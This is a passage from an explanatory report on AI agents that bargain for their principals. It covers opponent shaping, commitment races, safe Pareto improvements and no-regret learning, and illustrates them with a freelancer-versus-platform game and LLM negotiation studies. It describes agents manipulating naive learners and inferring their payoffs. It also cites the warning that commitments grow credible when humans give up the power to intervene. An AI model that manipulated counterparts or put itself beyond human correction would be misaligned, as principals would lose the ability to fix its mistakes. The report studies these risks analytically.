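One pairing of players with different standards of fairness scored 0.12, but the score rose to 0.92 when the players swapped standards. The first pairing probably failed because each player had the standard that favoured itself. Principals who choose their own agents' standards would tend to create that pairing. Some agents also mistook the other side's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

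Suppose that in the concert game, player 1 uses its strategy from a Bach equilibrium and player 2 uses its strategy from a Stravinsky equilibrium. Player 1 can't average more than 2 a round. If it could, it would gain by switching to its Bach strategy in the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't average more than 1. A mismatched pair can do worse than this, and gets nothing if the players always go to different concerts.

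In the demand game, two AIs that both favour an equal split can still do badly. Suppose each has learned to take turns by demanding 6 in odd-numbered weeks and 4 in even-numbered weeks. Both then get nothing in odd weeks and 4 in even weeks, so the freelancer averages 2 a week, half of what she could have secured by always demanding 4.

Agents that accept more than one standard avoid most of these failures, because they can switch to an opponent's standard when they recognise that it differs from their own, instead of punishing. But an opponent that accepts only one standard will then always get that standard. In the concert game, the player who prefers Bach gets 4 by insisting on Bach against a flexible opponent, an average of 3 if both are flexible and equally likely to end up at either concert, 2 by being flexible against an opponent that insists on Stravinsky, and 0 if both insist. The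 other player's payoffs for the same four combinations of its own and its opponent's behaviour are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Principals choosing how flexible to make their agents are therefore also playing Chicken.

### What makes the choice of agents escalate

Whether a principal gains by sending an aggressive agent depends largely on the opponent's best reply to aggression. In the tandem game, the two-firm market, Chicken and the freelancer's game, the best reply is to give way, so each principal gains by sending an aggressive agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to defect, so an aggressive agent gains little from an opponent that responds well, although it can still exploit a naive learner.

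What kind of contest follows depends on how much the two sides lose in a clash. In the two-firm market, a firm whose rival misreports earns 20.0 by misreporting too and 17.8 by staying truthful, so both misreport and the result is an arms race. In the demand game, a clash leaves both sides with nothing, so a principal who is certain the platform will hold out does better with a representative that accepts 4 than with one that is equally firm.

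Shaping need not escalate where both sides benefit from the same kind of cooperation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* simulates an economy and makes climate spending effective enough to create a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes but each would rather leave it to others. Companies and investors that learned by Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than ordinary learners, even those given an added reward for climate-friendly investment. The comparison covers only cases where everyone uses the same method, so a single company might still do better with a more selfish one.

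### Language-model agents

The most important pairing, two shapers against each other, is still untested for language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not include it in their Chicken experiments, where a naive learner averaged 1.01 against a shaper and 2.00 against another naive learner. If two shapers each averaged between 1.01 and 2.00, the principals would be in an arms race, since each would do better by choosing a shaper but both would end up worse off than with two naive learners. Above 2.00, both would gain by switching to shapers. Below 1.01, the choice of representative would itself be a game of Chicken, with each principal wanting a shaper only if the other chose a naive learner.

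The same researchers also trained a shaper on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs altered to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. It led its naive opponent to cooperate in every run, and the opponent's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Under the original payoffs, the shaper's principal would have earned about as much as the opponent. But a principal that cared only about its own income would still have chosen the selfish shaper, which earned 3.96.

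A principal can also influence a language model just by changing its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain for buyers and sellers in a supply chain, and varied how patient the instructions said the principal was. It measured patience as the share of a deal's value that remains after a round of delay. When a seller's true figure was 0.7, telling the model 0.9 gave the best average result for seven of the nine models. For buyers with lower patience, the accurate figure was most often best. The paper leaves for later work the case that would reveal an arms race, in which both principals choose what to tell their models.

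*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium for that situation as a pair of prompts where neither side could do better by rewriting only its own. If each side has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, an equilibrium always exists. It may still be bad for both sides, as it is for the two firms that misreport their costs.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full principals' game with language models. The study paired ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in five games. In Chicken, the most aggressive model went straight in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score of the ten, 69.6 out of 100. A smaller model from the same family never went straight and had the highest score, 87.5. In a market game like the one with two firms, the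 more aggressive models generally did better, which fits the theory. Larger models scored only slightly higher overall, with a correlation of 0.37 between size and payoff, so choosing a larger model is not a reliable way to win these games.

Each Chicken match lasted only one round, so the result doesn't show that aggression fails in repeated bargaining. No opponent could learn to swerve, and an aggressive model took losses from crashes without gaining anything from a reputation for firmness.

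Mammadli and colleagues also had automated selectors choose a model in each of 300 rounds. The best selector used Thompson sampling, which tries different models and increasingly favours those that have scored well. When selectors played each other in the market game, it scored 47.1, while a method designed for hostile opponents scored 22.1. But a principal who selects agents by their past results is a naive learner in the principals' game, so the other side could shape her choice of agent too. For example, the platform could use its toughest AI at a loss until the freelancer's selector learned to send her most accommodating representative.

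## Whether mutual shaping becomes a race to commit first

When two principals choose agents to play Chicken for them, the one who visibly commits to a tough agent first leaves the other to choose between yielding and crashing, so both have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in a 2019 online post, *The Commitment Races problem*.

### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how a situation arose, so it gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse. For the same reason, it will threaten any opponent it expects to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, each does best by committing before it learns what the other has done.

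Whether one agent commits "before" another depends on what each knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that predicts its opponent will certainly go straight will swerve, even if the two have never met. Agents that can predict each other could therefore race to commit purely by reasoning, and each would have a reason to stop thinking about the other and commit without knowing what it will do.

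If both sides commit in ignorance, their commitments may clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but have different standards for what counts as bullying. Suppose the freelancer and the platform can divide 10 units in any way, but she has too few working hours to earn more than 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two payoffs, which gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 6 for her and 10 for the platform, so she gets 3.75 and the platform gets 6.25. If her representative has bound itself to the first standard and the platform's AI to the second, they demand 11.25 units between them and get nothing, even though each AI was only trying to resist exploitation.

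Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each gains by committing early, even though all would gain if everyone thought for longer. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but they also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its own code. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily had no way to make the threat binding.

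Kokotajlo presented all this as tentative. He has since argued that the incentive to bully is strong if the other agents all give in to credible threats, but that if many of them refuse on principle to let anyone exploit them, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights. He expects advanced AIs to handle the problem at least as well as people do, though he still considers it a priority.

### How shaping resembles a commitment

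In a bargaining game, a shaper wins by making concession its opponent's best reply. The opponent must be able to predict the shaper and see no prospect of it yielding. In the game of chicken, Hutter compares a learner that moves towards always going straight to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The sooner a shaper reaches the point of always going straight, the fewer rounds it loses on the way, but if two shapers reach it together, they crash.

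The language-model experiments fit the first half of this argument. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that their shaper won at Chicken by sharply reducing how often it swerved early in training.

However, starting out aggressive was not enough to win. Even the opponent that began by going straight about three times in four ended with only 1.05 points a round. To win, a player has to keep going straight while it is losing, but this opponent was a naive learner and gave way once going straight was no longer the better move.

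### LOLA and M-FOS in Chicken

Lu and colleagues ran a version of Chicken in which crashing is far worse than in the games above. Two players who swerve get 0 each. If only one goes straight, that player gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. Each match lasted for 100 learning updates, and these are the average scores per round:

| First player against second player | First player | Second player |
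|---|---|---|
| LOLA against a naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| LOLA against M-FOS, random opening | 0.87 | −0.94 |
| LOLA against M-FOS, chosen opening | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |

After a single update from most random starting points, LOLA goes straight with high probability. This works against a naive learner, which gives way, but when both players use LOLA, both go straight. The players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so an average payoff of −85.96 means they crashed about 86% of the time.

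M-FOS, which exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, lost to it here. By default, M-FOS starts with a random strategy and can only choose a new one after the first episode. By then LOLA has already begun to go straight, and the best M-FOS can do is swerve. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening strategy, it could act one update earlier, and that was enough to reverse the result. M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5, which is what they would get if M-FOS won nearly every round and they crashed in about one round out of 200.

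Another program, M-MAML, learns a good opening strategy but then updates like a naive learner. Playing against LOLA, it scored −0.42 to LOLA's 0.40, a much smaller loss than M-FOS had with a random opening. Choosing the opening therefore helped even a program that didn't shape its opponent afterwards.

These results support the claims that firmness wins and that committing early helps, but they give less support to the claim that two shapers must collide. Two M-FOS players averaged −0.01, so they almost never crashed. Their gradual training schedule had exposed them to an opponent that might not yield.

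LOLA's crashes also look more like errors than deliberate gambles. With these payoffs, going straight is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 99% likely to swerve. LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which would swerve, and it has no way to correct that assumption when it faces another LOLA player, which doesn't. A more capable agent with the same aims might notice the mistake after a few crashes.

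### The same crash in later work

*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2019 and revised since, includes a similar test with a less extreme version of Chicken. If both players swerve, each gets 0. If only one goes straight, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2. If they crash, each gets −4. Going straight is the better choice when the other player is more than two-thirds likely to swerve, which is also the freelancer's threshold for demanding 6.

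The opponent was LOQA, a successor to LOLA from 2024. It models the other player as a learner that estimates the value of each move and favours the better ones, and it chooses its own strategy for its effect on those estimates. It faced three kinds of player:

- A player that counts its opponent's past moves, much as the freelancer does, gave way, and LOQA got the outcome it preferred.
- A player that models its opponent as such a counter expected LOQA to give way. LOQA never did, and the two stayed locked in mutual crashes at −4 each.
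- A player that keeps several models of its opponent, and trusts those that have predicted its moves best, recognised that LOQA would not yield. It swerved and got −2.

Results with POLA, another successor to LOLA, followed the same pattern. So the crash does occur between newer methods, with stakes in the same proportion as the freelancer's. The second player had done well against an older learning program that adapts to its opponent, because that program gave way, but the same approach failed against an opponent that was just as unwilling to give way.

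The third player shows that a learner can escape the crash by testing its beliefs about the other side, but it escapes by losing. Losing saves it a worthwhile two points a round compared with crashing, but also makes stubborn play profitable for LOQA.

### A stand-off over fifty rounds

Suppose the freelancer and the platform play the demand game for 50 rounds, and both start by demanding 6. If one side concedes at once, it gets 4 a round, or 200 in total, and the other gets 300. If one side concedes only after m rounds, the other gets 6(50 − m), which is more than the 200 it would have got by conceding at once only if m is 16 or less.

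| Rounds before one side yields | Winner | Loser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 5 | 270 | 180 | 450 |
| 16 | 204 | 136 | 340 |
| 17 | 198 | 132 | 330 |
| 50 (neither yields) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A side that wins after 16 rounds ends up only 4 units better off than if it had surrendered at the start, while the loser ends up 64 units worse off than if it had done so.

A sensible player can continue past round 16, because the income already lost is gone whatever either side does. With r rounds left, conceding is worth 4r. Holding out for one more round, then conceding if that fails, is worth 6r if the other side yields now and 4(r − 1) if it doesn't. Holding out is better when the chance of the other side yielding is above 2/(r + 2), which is 3.8% at the start and still only 5.6% after 16 rounds. So a player who would have refused a 20-round stand-off can end up in one by deciding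 one round at a time.

Suppose both sides yield with this probability in each round, and a side that has yielded keeps demanding 4. Each is then indifferent between yielding and holding out, so neither gains by changing its plan. They have a 23% chance of still clashing after 16 rounds. On average, each side gets 200, which it could have had by conceding at once, and a fifth of the 500 units goes to waste.

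### What separates shaping from a commitment race

The table's last row shows what happens if both sides bind themselves to 6 for the whole contract. Players who are only shaping each other can stop before reaching that outcome. The platform can't change the freelancer's expectations until she has seen its demands, and it forgoes 4 units in each round she holds out. A shaping contest therefore takes time, and the losses add up while both sides can still change course. By contrast, in the race that Kokotajlo describes, agents may make irreversible choices before any contact and only later learn that those choices were incompatible.

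This difference shrinks if the learning happens before deployment. A company can train an AI against simulated opponents for months, then release it with whatever firmness it has learned and leave it fixed until the next update. M-FOS with a chosen opening had similarly practised against LOLA and began each match with a strategy prepared for it. If the freelancer's provider and the platform both release stubborn AIs at the same time, neither may discover the problem until the AIs meet. If ten rounds remain before either can send an update, the two sides would waste a total of 100 units.

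Principals may also give up their own ability to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to AI. If the freelancer gave up the power to overrule her representative, she would look firmer, but nobody could correct a mistaken instruction.

Mutual shaping therefore becomes a commitment race to the extent that both sides fix their strategies before they meet and can't revise them afterwards, not merely because they model each other's learning. How often each principal can update or recall its agent probably matters more for this than how many layers of modelling the agent contains.

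### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The two sides can avoid incompatible commitments by making each commitment conditional on the other. The freelancer's representative could commit to taking turns if the platform's AI makes the same commitment, and to demanding 6 otherwise. If both commit to taking turns, each averages 5. A platform that dropped out would face a demand of 6 every time and could get at most 4.

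In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian (2025) let learning agents propose plans for their future moves and voluntarily commit to them. The agents learn by trial and error when to do so. In tasks that mixed shared and conflicting interests, they learned faster and earned more than agents trained with the comparison methods.

Conditional commitments can make unfair agreements stable as well as fair ones. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain, they can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. In the freelancer's game, that includes every division from 4 for her and 6 for the platform to 6 for her and 4 for the platform. The platform could offer to accept 5.9 on average, leaving her 4.1, and threaten to demand 6 if she refuses. The two sides could then race to publish their conditions first. And if verifying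 a commitment takes a while, each may lock in its own before seeing the other's.

Bargaining can also fail because one side has information that it can't safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the brink of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and country 2 fights if its army is strong. Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then attack it, which it would not risk if it had to guess between two possible locations.

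Their solution is a device that discloses information only to an opponent that has submitted a matching device. It works in these steps:

1. Each player submits a device that fixes how it will act and what it will disclose, depending on the other player's device.
2. If the devices match, each player discloses its information and plays its part of the agreed outcome.
3. If one player has submitted something else, the other discloses nothing to it and carries out a punishment.

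DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with such devices can reach any achievable outcome, including efficient ones, that each player expects to be at least as good for it as the punishment, given what it knows at the start. They also showed how to build the devices as programs by extending Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent.

The freelancer's equivalent of the inspection might be proof that another client will pay her 5 a week. This should persuade the platform to stop demanding 6, but the accounts containing that proof might also show which months she is short of work. A conditional device would let her representative open the accounts only to an AI that had verifiably bound itself not to exploit the other information in them. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that existing systems had no such abilities, and they treated their result as an upper limit on how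 well very transparent agents could cooperate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The proposals so far require the two sides to agree on an outcome. A safe Pareto improvement instead changes the game so that no principal does worse than before, regardless of how the representatives would have played the original. The two sides still disagree over their shares, but a clash does less harm.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate it with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send armies to demand the desert, the result is war. These are the payoffs when both countries arm:

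| | Demand the desert | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country arms, rival demands do no damage, and each country gets 1. But neither will disarm alone, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5.

The countries can solve this by each telling its commission to stay unarmed but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions still face the numbers in the table, so they have no reason to play differently from before. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one, since otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

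Neither country needs to estimate how likely war was. If the commissions would have played the equilibrium in which each randomly demands the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war would never have happened, neither country is worse off. The argument assumes that representatives don't choose moves that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

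The freelancer and the platform could apply the same idea by letting their representatives make demands on paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider this more flexible arrangement, in which principals attach new outcomes to their representatives' choices.

| Demands on paper | Representatives' scores | Actual payments |
|---|---|---|
| One demands 6, the other 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Both demand 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
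| Both demand 6 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

The representatives act to raise their scores, so they bargain as before. If a stand-off lasts 16 rounds, the winner's principal now gets 284 instead of 204, and the loser's principal gets 216 instead of 136.

However, the scheme gives the freelancer a reason to replace her representative with one that never concedes, because a paper clash pays her 5 and conceding pays her 4. A platform that expects this may refuse to take part. Paying only 4 each after a clash weakens the incentive. After 16 rounds, the winner's principal would then get 268 and the loser's 200, exactly what the loser would have got by conceding at once. But a principal would still risk nothing by sending a stubborn representative. To keep the improvement safe, the two sides have to fix how their representatives bargain before they make clashes harmless, or find some other guarantee that neither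 will demand more because clashes are harmless.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use renegotiation instead of changed scores. Each side submits a program that bargains in its usual way. If the programs clash and both can renegotiate, each proposes outcomes that are better for both sides, and they adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, players are willing to use programs that leave each player no worse off than if that player had conceded fully. In the freelancer's game, that minimum is 4. They prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

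Sauerberg and Oesterheld use symbolic choices instead of false scores. The real payoffs of these choices keep the structure of the original game but are better for at least one player and worse for none. Letting the players pay each other makes such improvements far more common in randomly generated games, but it doesn't help in the freelancer's game. When one side demands 6 and the other 4, they already share all 10 units, so neither could get more without the other getting less. Each side's payoffs of 4 and 6 are therefore fixed, and the other outcomes can't be improved without changing the structure of the game.

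An outside investor could get round this. The two sides agree to produce the full 10 units every week, but to pay themselves only what the demands they make on paper would have earned. The investor gets the rest, which is 10 units after a clash, 2 if both demanded 4, and nothing otherwise. If the representatives play the random equilibrium described at the start, the investor's share averages 2 units a week. If the investor pays 2 for it, split equally, each side's average income rises from 4 to 5. The investor gains from clashes, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that it have no influence on the bargaining. They also require that the two sides make no other commitments before the sale and don't learn the price until they have finished bargaining, since a high price would suggest that a clash is likely.

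All of these schemes need enforceable promises, though the parties may not have to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the other players or an outside observer can check afterwards. For example, an auditor could compare the payments with the paper demands, and an ordinary contract could set a penalty for any difference.

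### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

A forum post of April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would not need to rush to commit. According to the post, an agent loses the chance to commit first only when it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes and choose a reasonable demand before it looks.

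The post also proposes a way to limit the losses from small misjudgements. Each side commits to a share of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its commitment. If both demand d per cent, with d at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent, or nothing if that is negative. Two demands of 51% leave each side with 47%. Two demands of 60%, or 6 units out of 10, leave each with 20%, or 2 units, whereas the demand game would leave them with nothing.

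A few days later, the post's author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent makes an exception for opponents that committed before considering whether anyone would make one. Yielding to these opponents avoids a damaging fight and doesn't encourage them, because they didn't commit in the hope of an exception. But if many agents reason this way, opponents that commit without thinking do well, and the race returns. The author still believes that the graded penalties would stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

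A representative faces a trade-off between bargaining power and giving the best reply. If it always gives the best reply, it will accept 4 from any platform that has bound itself to demanding 6. It can discourage such commitments by sometimes refusing. Suppose that in one week out of five, chosen at random, it responds to a fixed demand of 6 by demanding 6 itself. The platform then averages 4.8, so a platform that foresees this does better to take turns and average 5. But if the platform has already bound itself, refusing can't change its demand and only lowers the freelancer's average from 4 to 3.2.

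The better policy depends on how many opponents anticipate refusal and respond to it, and greater intelligence alone doesn't determine that. The platform can also use the same policy to defend its own idea of a fair share. If it considers 6 fair, it will see the freelancer's demand for equal turns as the exploitation, and the two AIs will punish each other.

### An unwilling platform

Most of these remedies need the platform's consent. The freelancer can publish a conditional commitment by herself, but if the platform ignores it, she is left with the penalty she announced, which is to demand 6, and the stand-off that follows. Conditional disclosure protects her information from a platform that submits no matching device, but she can't use it to persuade that platform of anything.

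The platform is more likely to accept a safe Pareto improvement than turn-taking. If it is sure she will yield, it loses a unit a week by agreeing to take turns, but it loses nothing by agreeing to make clashes harmless. It might still refuse if it thought the agreement would make her more stubborn. If it accepts, she gains only protection against lost weeks, because a representative that would have yielded still yields and she still gets 4.

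In some games one side can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first manages it, and the second is tempted to steal it. If the second robot's owner binds it not to steal, the first no longer has to guard the resource, and both owners are better off whichever project the robots then choose. The freelancer cannot make such an improvement alone, because when the platform demands 6, her only way to prevent a clash is to accept 4.

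Without the platform's cooperation, her representative can still watch for signs that the platform's AI will not yield, as the third player did against LOQA, and limit its losses. It might hold out for the first five of the 50 rounds and then concede. If that fails, she gets 180, compared with 200 for conceding at once. If the platform yields after the fifth round, she gets 270, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than two in nine. But she has to keep the limit secret, because a platform that knows about it will wait. Five clashes followed by 45 rounds at 6 would earn the platform 270, compared with 200 if it conceded at once.

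## Representatives built to resist shaping instead of shaping back

Two designs work without the representative having to predict how the platform's AI will learn. One uses a learning rule that limits what any opponent can gain by manipulating it. The other checks whether the opponent is behaving as expected and penalizes exploitation if it isn't.

### Regret and swap regret

Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by making one fixed move throughout, with the opponent's moves unchanged. Let aₜ be the opponent's move in round t, bₜ the learner's move, and u(aₜ, bₜ) the learner's payoff. Then

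regret = max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Under a no-regret rule, expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The freelancer's counting rule lacks this property. Suppose the platform uses her record to predict whether she will demand 6 or 4, and then demands the same. Her estimate q stays near 2/3, and both sides demand 6 in about one week out of three. She averages 2.67 when she could have had 4 every week, so her regret stays at 1.33 a week. The platform also averages only 2.67, so it would do this only out of spite. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every rule without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent can predict its next move exactly. Standard no-regret rules therefore randomise. One of them, Exponential Weights, favours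 the moves that would have earned the most so far.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the move the learner made and asks whether another move would have been better in each group. If f is a rule that assigns a replacement to every move, then

swap regret = max over f of Σₜ [u(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

In the demand game, the rule f could be "replace each demand of 6 with 4, and leave demands of 4 alone". Ordinary regret covers only the rules that replace every move with a single fixed move. A learner with low swap regret therefore has low regret too, but the reverse is not always true.

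### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes a game in which a leader can earn well above its Stackelberg value. The version below sets one small payoff to 0.1 and lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
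| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader that commits to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom can average at most 0, which is the game's Stackelberg value. To do better, it would need to play Bottom more than half the time while the learner plays Right. But the learner's best reply to that mix is Mid, where the leader loses 2.

The leader does better by changing its behaviour halfway through. Suppose the game lasts 200 rounds and the learner always makes the move that would have earned the most so far.

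1. The leader plays Top for 100 rounds, and the learner plays Left. At the end of this phase, the running totals are 10 for Left, −100 for Mid and 0 for Right.
2. The leader switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, but the learner stays with it for ten rounds, until its total has fallen to 0.
3. The learner then plays Right for the last 90 rounds. Mid would earn 1 in each of them, but its total starts this phase at −90 and doesn't catch up until the game is over.

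The leader earns 180, or 0.9 a round. The learner finishes with 0, which is what it would have earned by always playing Mid or always playing Right, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 90, because playing Mid instead of Right in the last 90 rounds would have earned it 90.

The learner in this example doesn't randomise, but the result also holds for learners that do. Exponential Weights and several other common rules are "mean-based": they rarely choose a move whose past total is far behind the best. Deng and colleagues proved that the same trick works against all of them. Mark Braverman and colleagues had similarly shown in 2018 that a seller who repeatedly sells to a single mean-based buyer can extract the buyer's entire gain from trade.

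### Why low swap regret prevents this

A learner with low swap regret would not have stayed with Right. It keeps a separate record of the rounds when it played Right, and after one such round the totals are −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right. It therefore soon moves to Mid, and the leader loses 2 a round.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to build such a learner. It runs one ordinary no-regret program for each move. Each program learns mainly from the rounds in which its move was likely, and recommends what to play instead of that move. The learner chooses the probabilities of its moves so that applying these recommendations would leave them unchanged.

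Low swap regret protects the learner by keeping the leader's average payoff from rising much above its Stackelberg value, V. To prove this, take all the rounds in which the learner made some move b, and let α be the mix of moves the leader made in those rounds. If swap regret is negligible, b is almost a best reply to α, since otherwise the learner would have done better by replacing b. The leader therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to α and receiving b in reply, which is at most V by definition. The same holds for every move the learner made, so the leader's overall average is at most V plus an amount that vanishes along with the swap regret.

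*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that a no-regret rule resists manipulation in two-player games if and only if it is a no-swap-regret rule. Against such a rule, an opponent can do no better in the long run than repeat one fixed mix of moves. A representative that uses a no-swap-regret rule doesn't need to model its opponent.

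### The opponent still leads

This protection is useless in the demand game. It holds the platform to its Stackelberg value of 6, which is already the most the platform can get in any single round. If the platform demands 6 every week, any no-regret representative will end up demanding 4. A wider choice of demands would make things worse, because if each side could demand any whole number from 1 to 9, a platform that committed to 9 would get 9.

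A no-swap-regret guarantee adds nothing here either, because the representative has only two moves. Deng and colleagues showed that in this case, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent a leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value.

Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed. When both sides demand 6, the representative's regret rises by 4, even if its refusal to yield would have made the platform back down. Limiting the representative's regret therefore also limits how long it can hold out.

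Hartline gives a bound for calculating that limit. With k moves, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, the average regret of Exponential Weights is at most 2h√(ln k / n). In the demand game h is 6 and k is 2, so total regret is at most about 10√n units, enough for 2.5√n weeks of refusal. On a 52-week contract that is 18 weeks, just long enough to make a shaping campaign unprofitable, because the platform breaks even if the conflict takes up a third of the contract. But √n grows more slowly than n, so on any contract longer than about 56 weeks, a representative whose regret stays within this bound gives way soon enough for the platform to profit, and a tighter guarantee would make it give way even sooner.

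A no-swap-regret opponent also gives a player a reason to abandon no-swap-regret learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that in almost any game without an equilibrium in fixed moves, a player facing such an opponent can gain significantly by doing so. The demand game has equilibria in fixed moves, but the incentive exists there too, because a platform facing a no-swap-regret learner can get 6 just by demanding it.

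### Private information, slow learning and several learners

The guarantee applies to games in which neither side has private information and each makes a single move per round. In real bargaining, the platform may not know which weeks the freelancer is busier, and the two sides exchange offers before they settle. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that low "profile swap regret" is necessary and sufficient for resisting manipulation in games with these features. Measuring it from a record of play is computationally hard, but the paper gives an efficient rule that keeps it low.

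The guarantee also applies only in the long run, which can take many rounds to reach. Hartline gives a game in which the learner gains a small amount ε by choosing Right instead of Left when the leader plays Up. The leader gets 1 if the learner chooses Left and 0 otherwise. If ε is 0.01, a learner whose average regret has fallen to 0.005 may still be choosing Left half the time, which gives the leader 0.5 a round even though its Stackelberg value is 0. In the demand game, the bound on Exponential Weights takes nearly 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.1 units a round. That many rounds would take a freelancer paid weekly 192 years, though two programs that deal with each other every minute could play them in a week.

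An opponent that knows the learning rule can try to profit from the learner's remaining regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies this in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent can get at most the value of the game plus the learner's total regret, and it has to exploit the learner's particular update rule to get all of that.

A platform usually deals with many freelancers at once. Collina and colleagues proved that it may be able to manipulate them as a group even if they all use no-swap-regret representatives. They constructed rules that protect the whole group, and an extended version still gives each of the other representatives low swap regret if one abandons the scheme. But the representatives must compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round, and Collina and colleagues showed that no general method can avoid a computation this hard.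 Sharing a secret source of random numbers would reduce the problem to the two-player case, but competing freelancers may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

A group of learners can also keep a leader from getting its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 whenever they coordinate, which they can do in two ways. The leader gets 1 from one of these outcomes and 0 from the other, and it has no move that could make the learners switch. If they start in the outcome that gives the leader 0, they have no regret and no reason to leave, so the leader gets 0 in every round. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners settle on the outcome it prefers. With one learner, under mild conditions, it could have secured almost all of that value.

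### Hiding payoffs and the learning rule

A platform that wants to lead has to know what the freelancer will accept. If she has no other work, committing to 6 earns it 6. If another client would pay her 5 a week, she will turn down the remaining 4, and the same commitment earns the platform nothing.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a platform has no sure way to steer a no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs, though it could if it knew them. The platform can't be sure of finding them out, because a no-regret rule restricts only total regret. A learner can set a limit on its regret and, within that limit, make moves that mislead anyone trying to work out its payoffs.

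The protection weakens once the opponent knows how the learner updates. Suppose a representative with two moves always shifts towards whichever would have been better in the last round. The platform can try a mix of demands and use the direction of the shift to work out whether the mix was above or below the threshold. Each test halves the threshold's possible range, so ten tests locate it to within a thousandth of the original range. Zhang and colleagues also describe a method for learners with more than two moves that use a common update rule with known step sizes. The opponent repeats each of its own moves many times and calculates the learner's payoffs from how the learner's strategy shifts. Adding random noise to the updates only slows this down, because the noise averages out.

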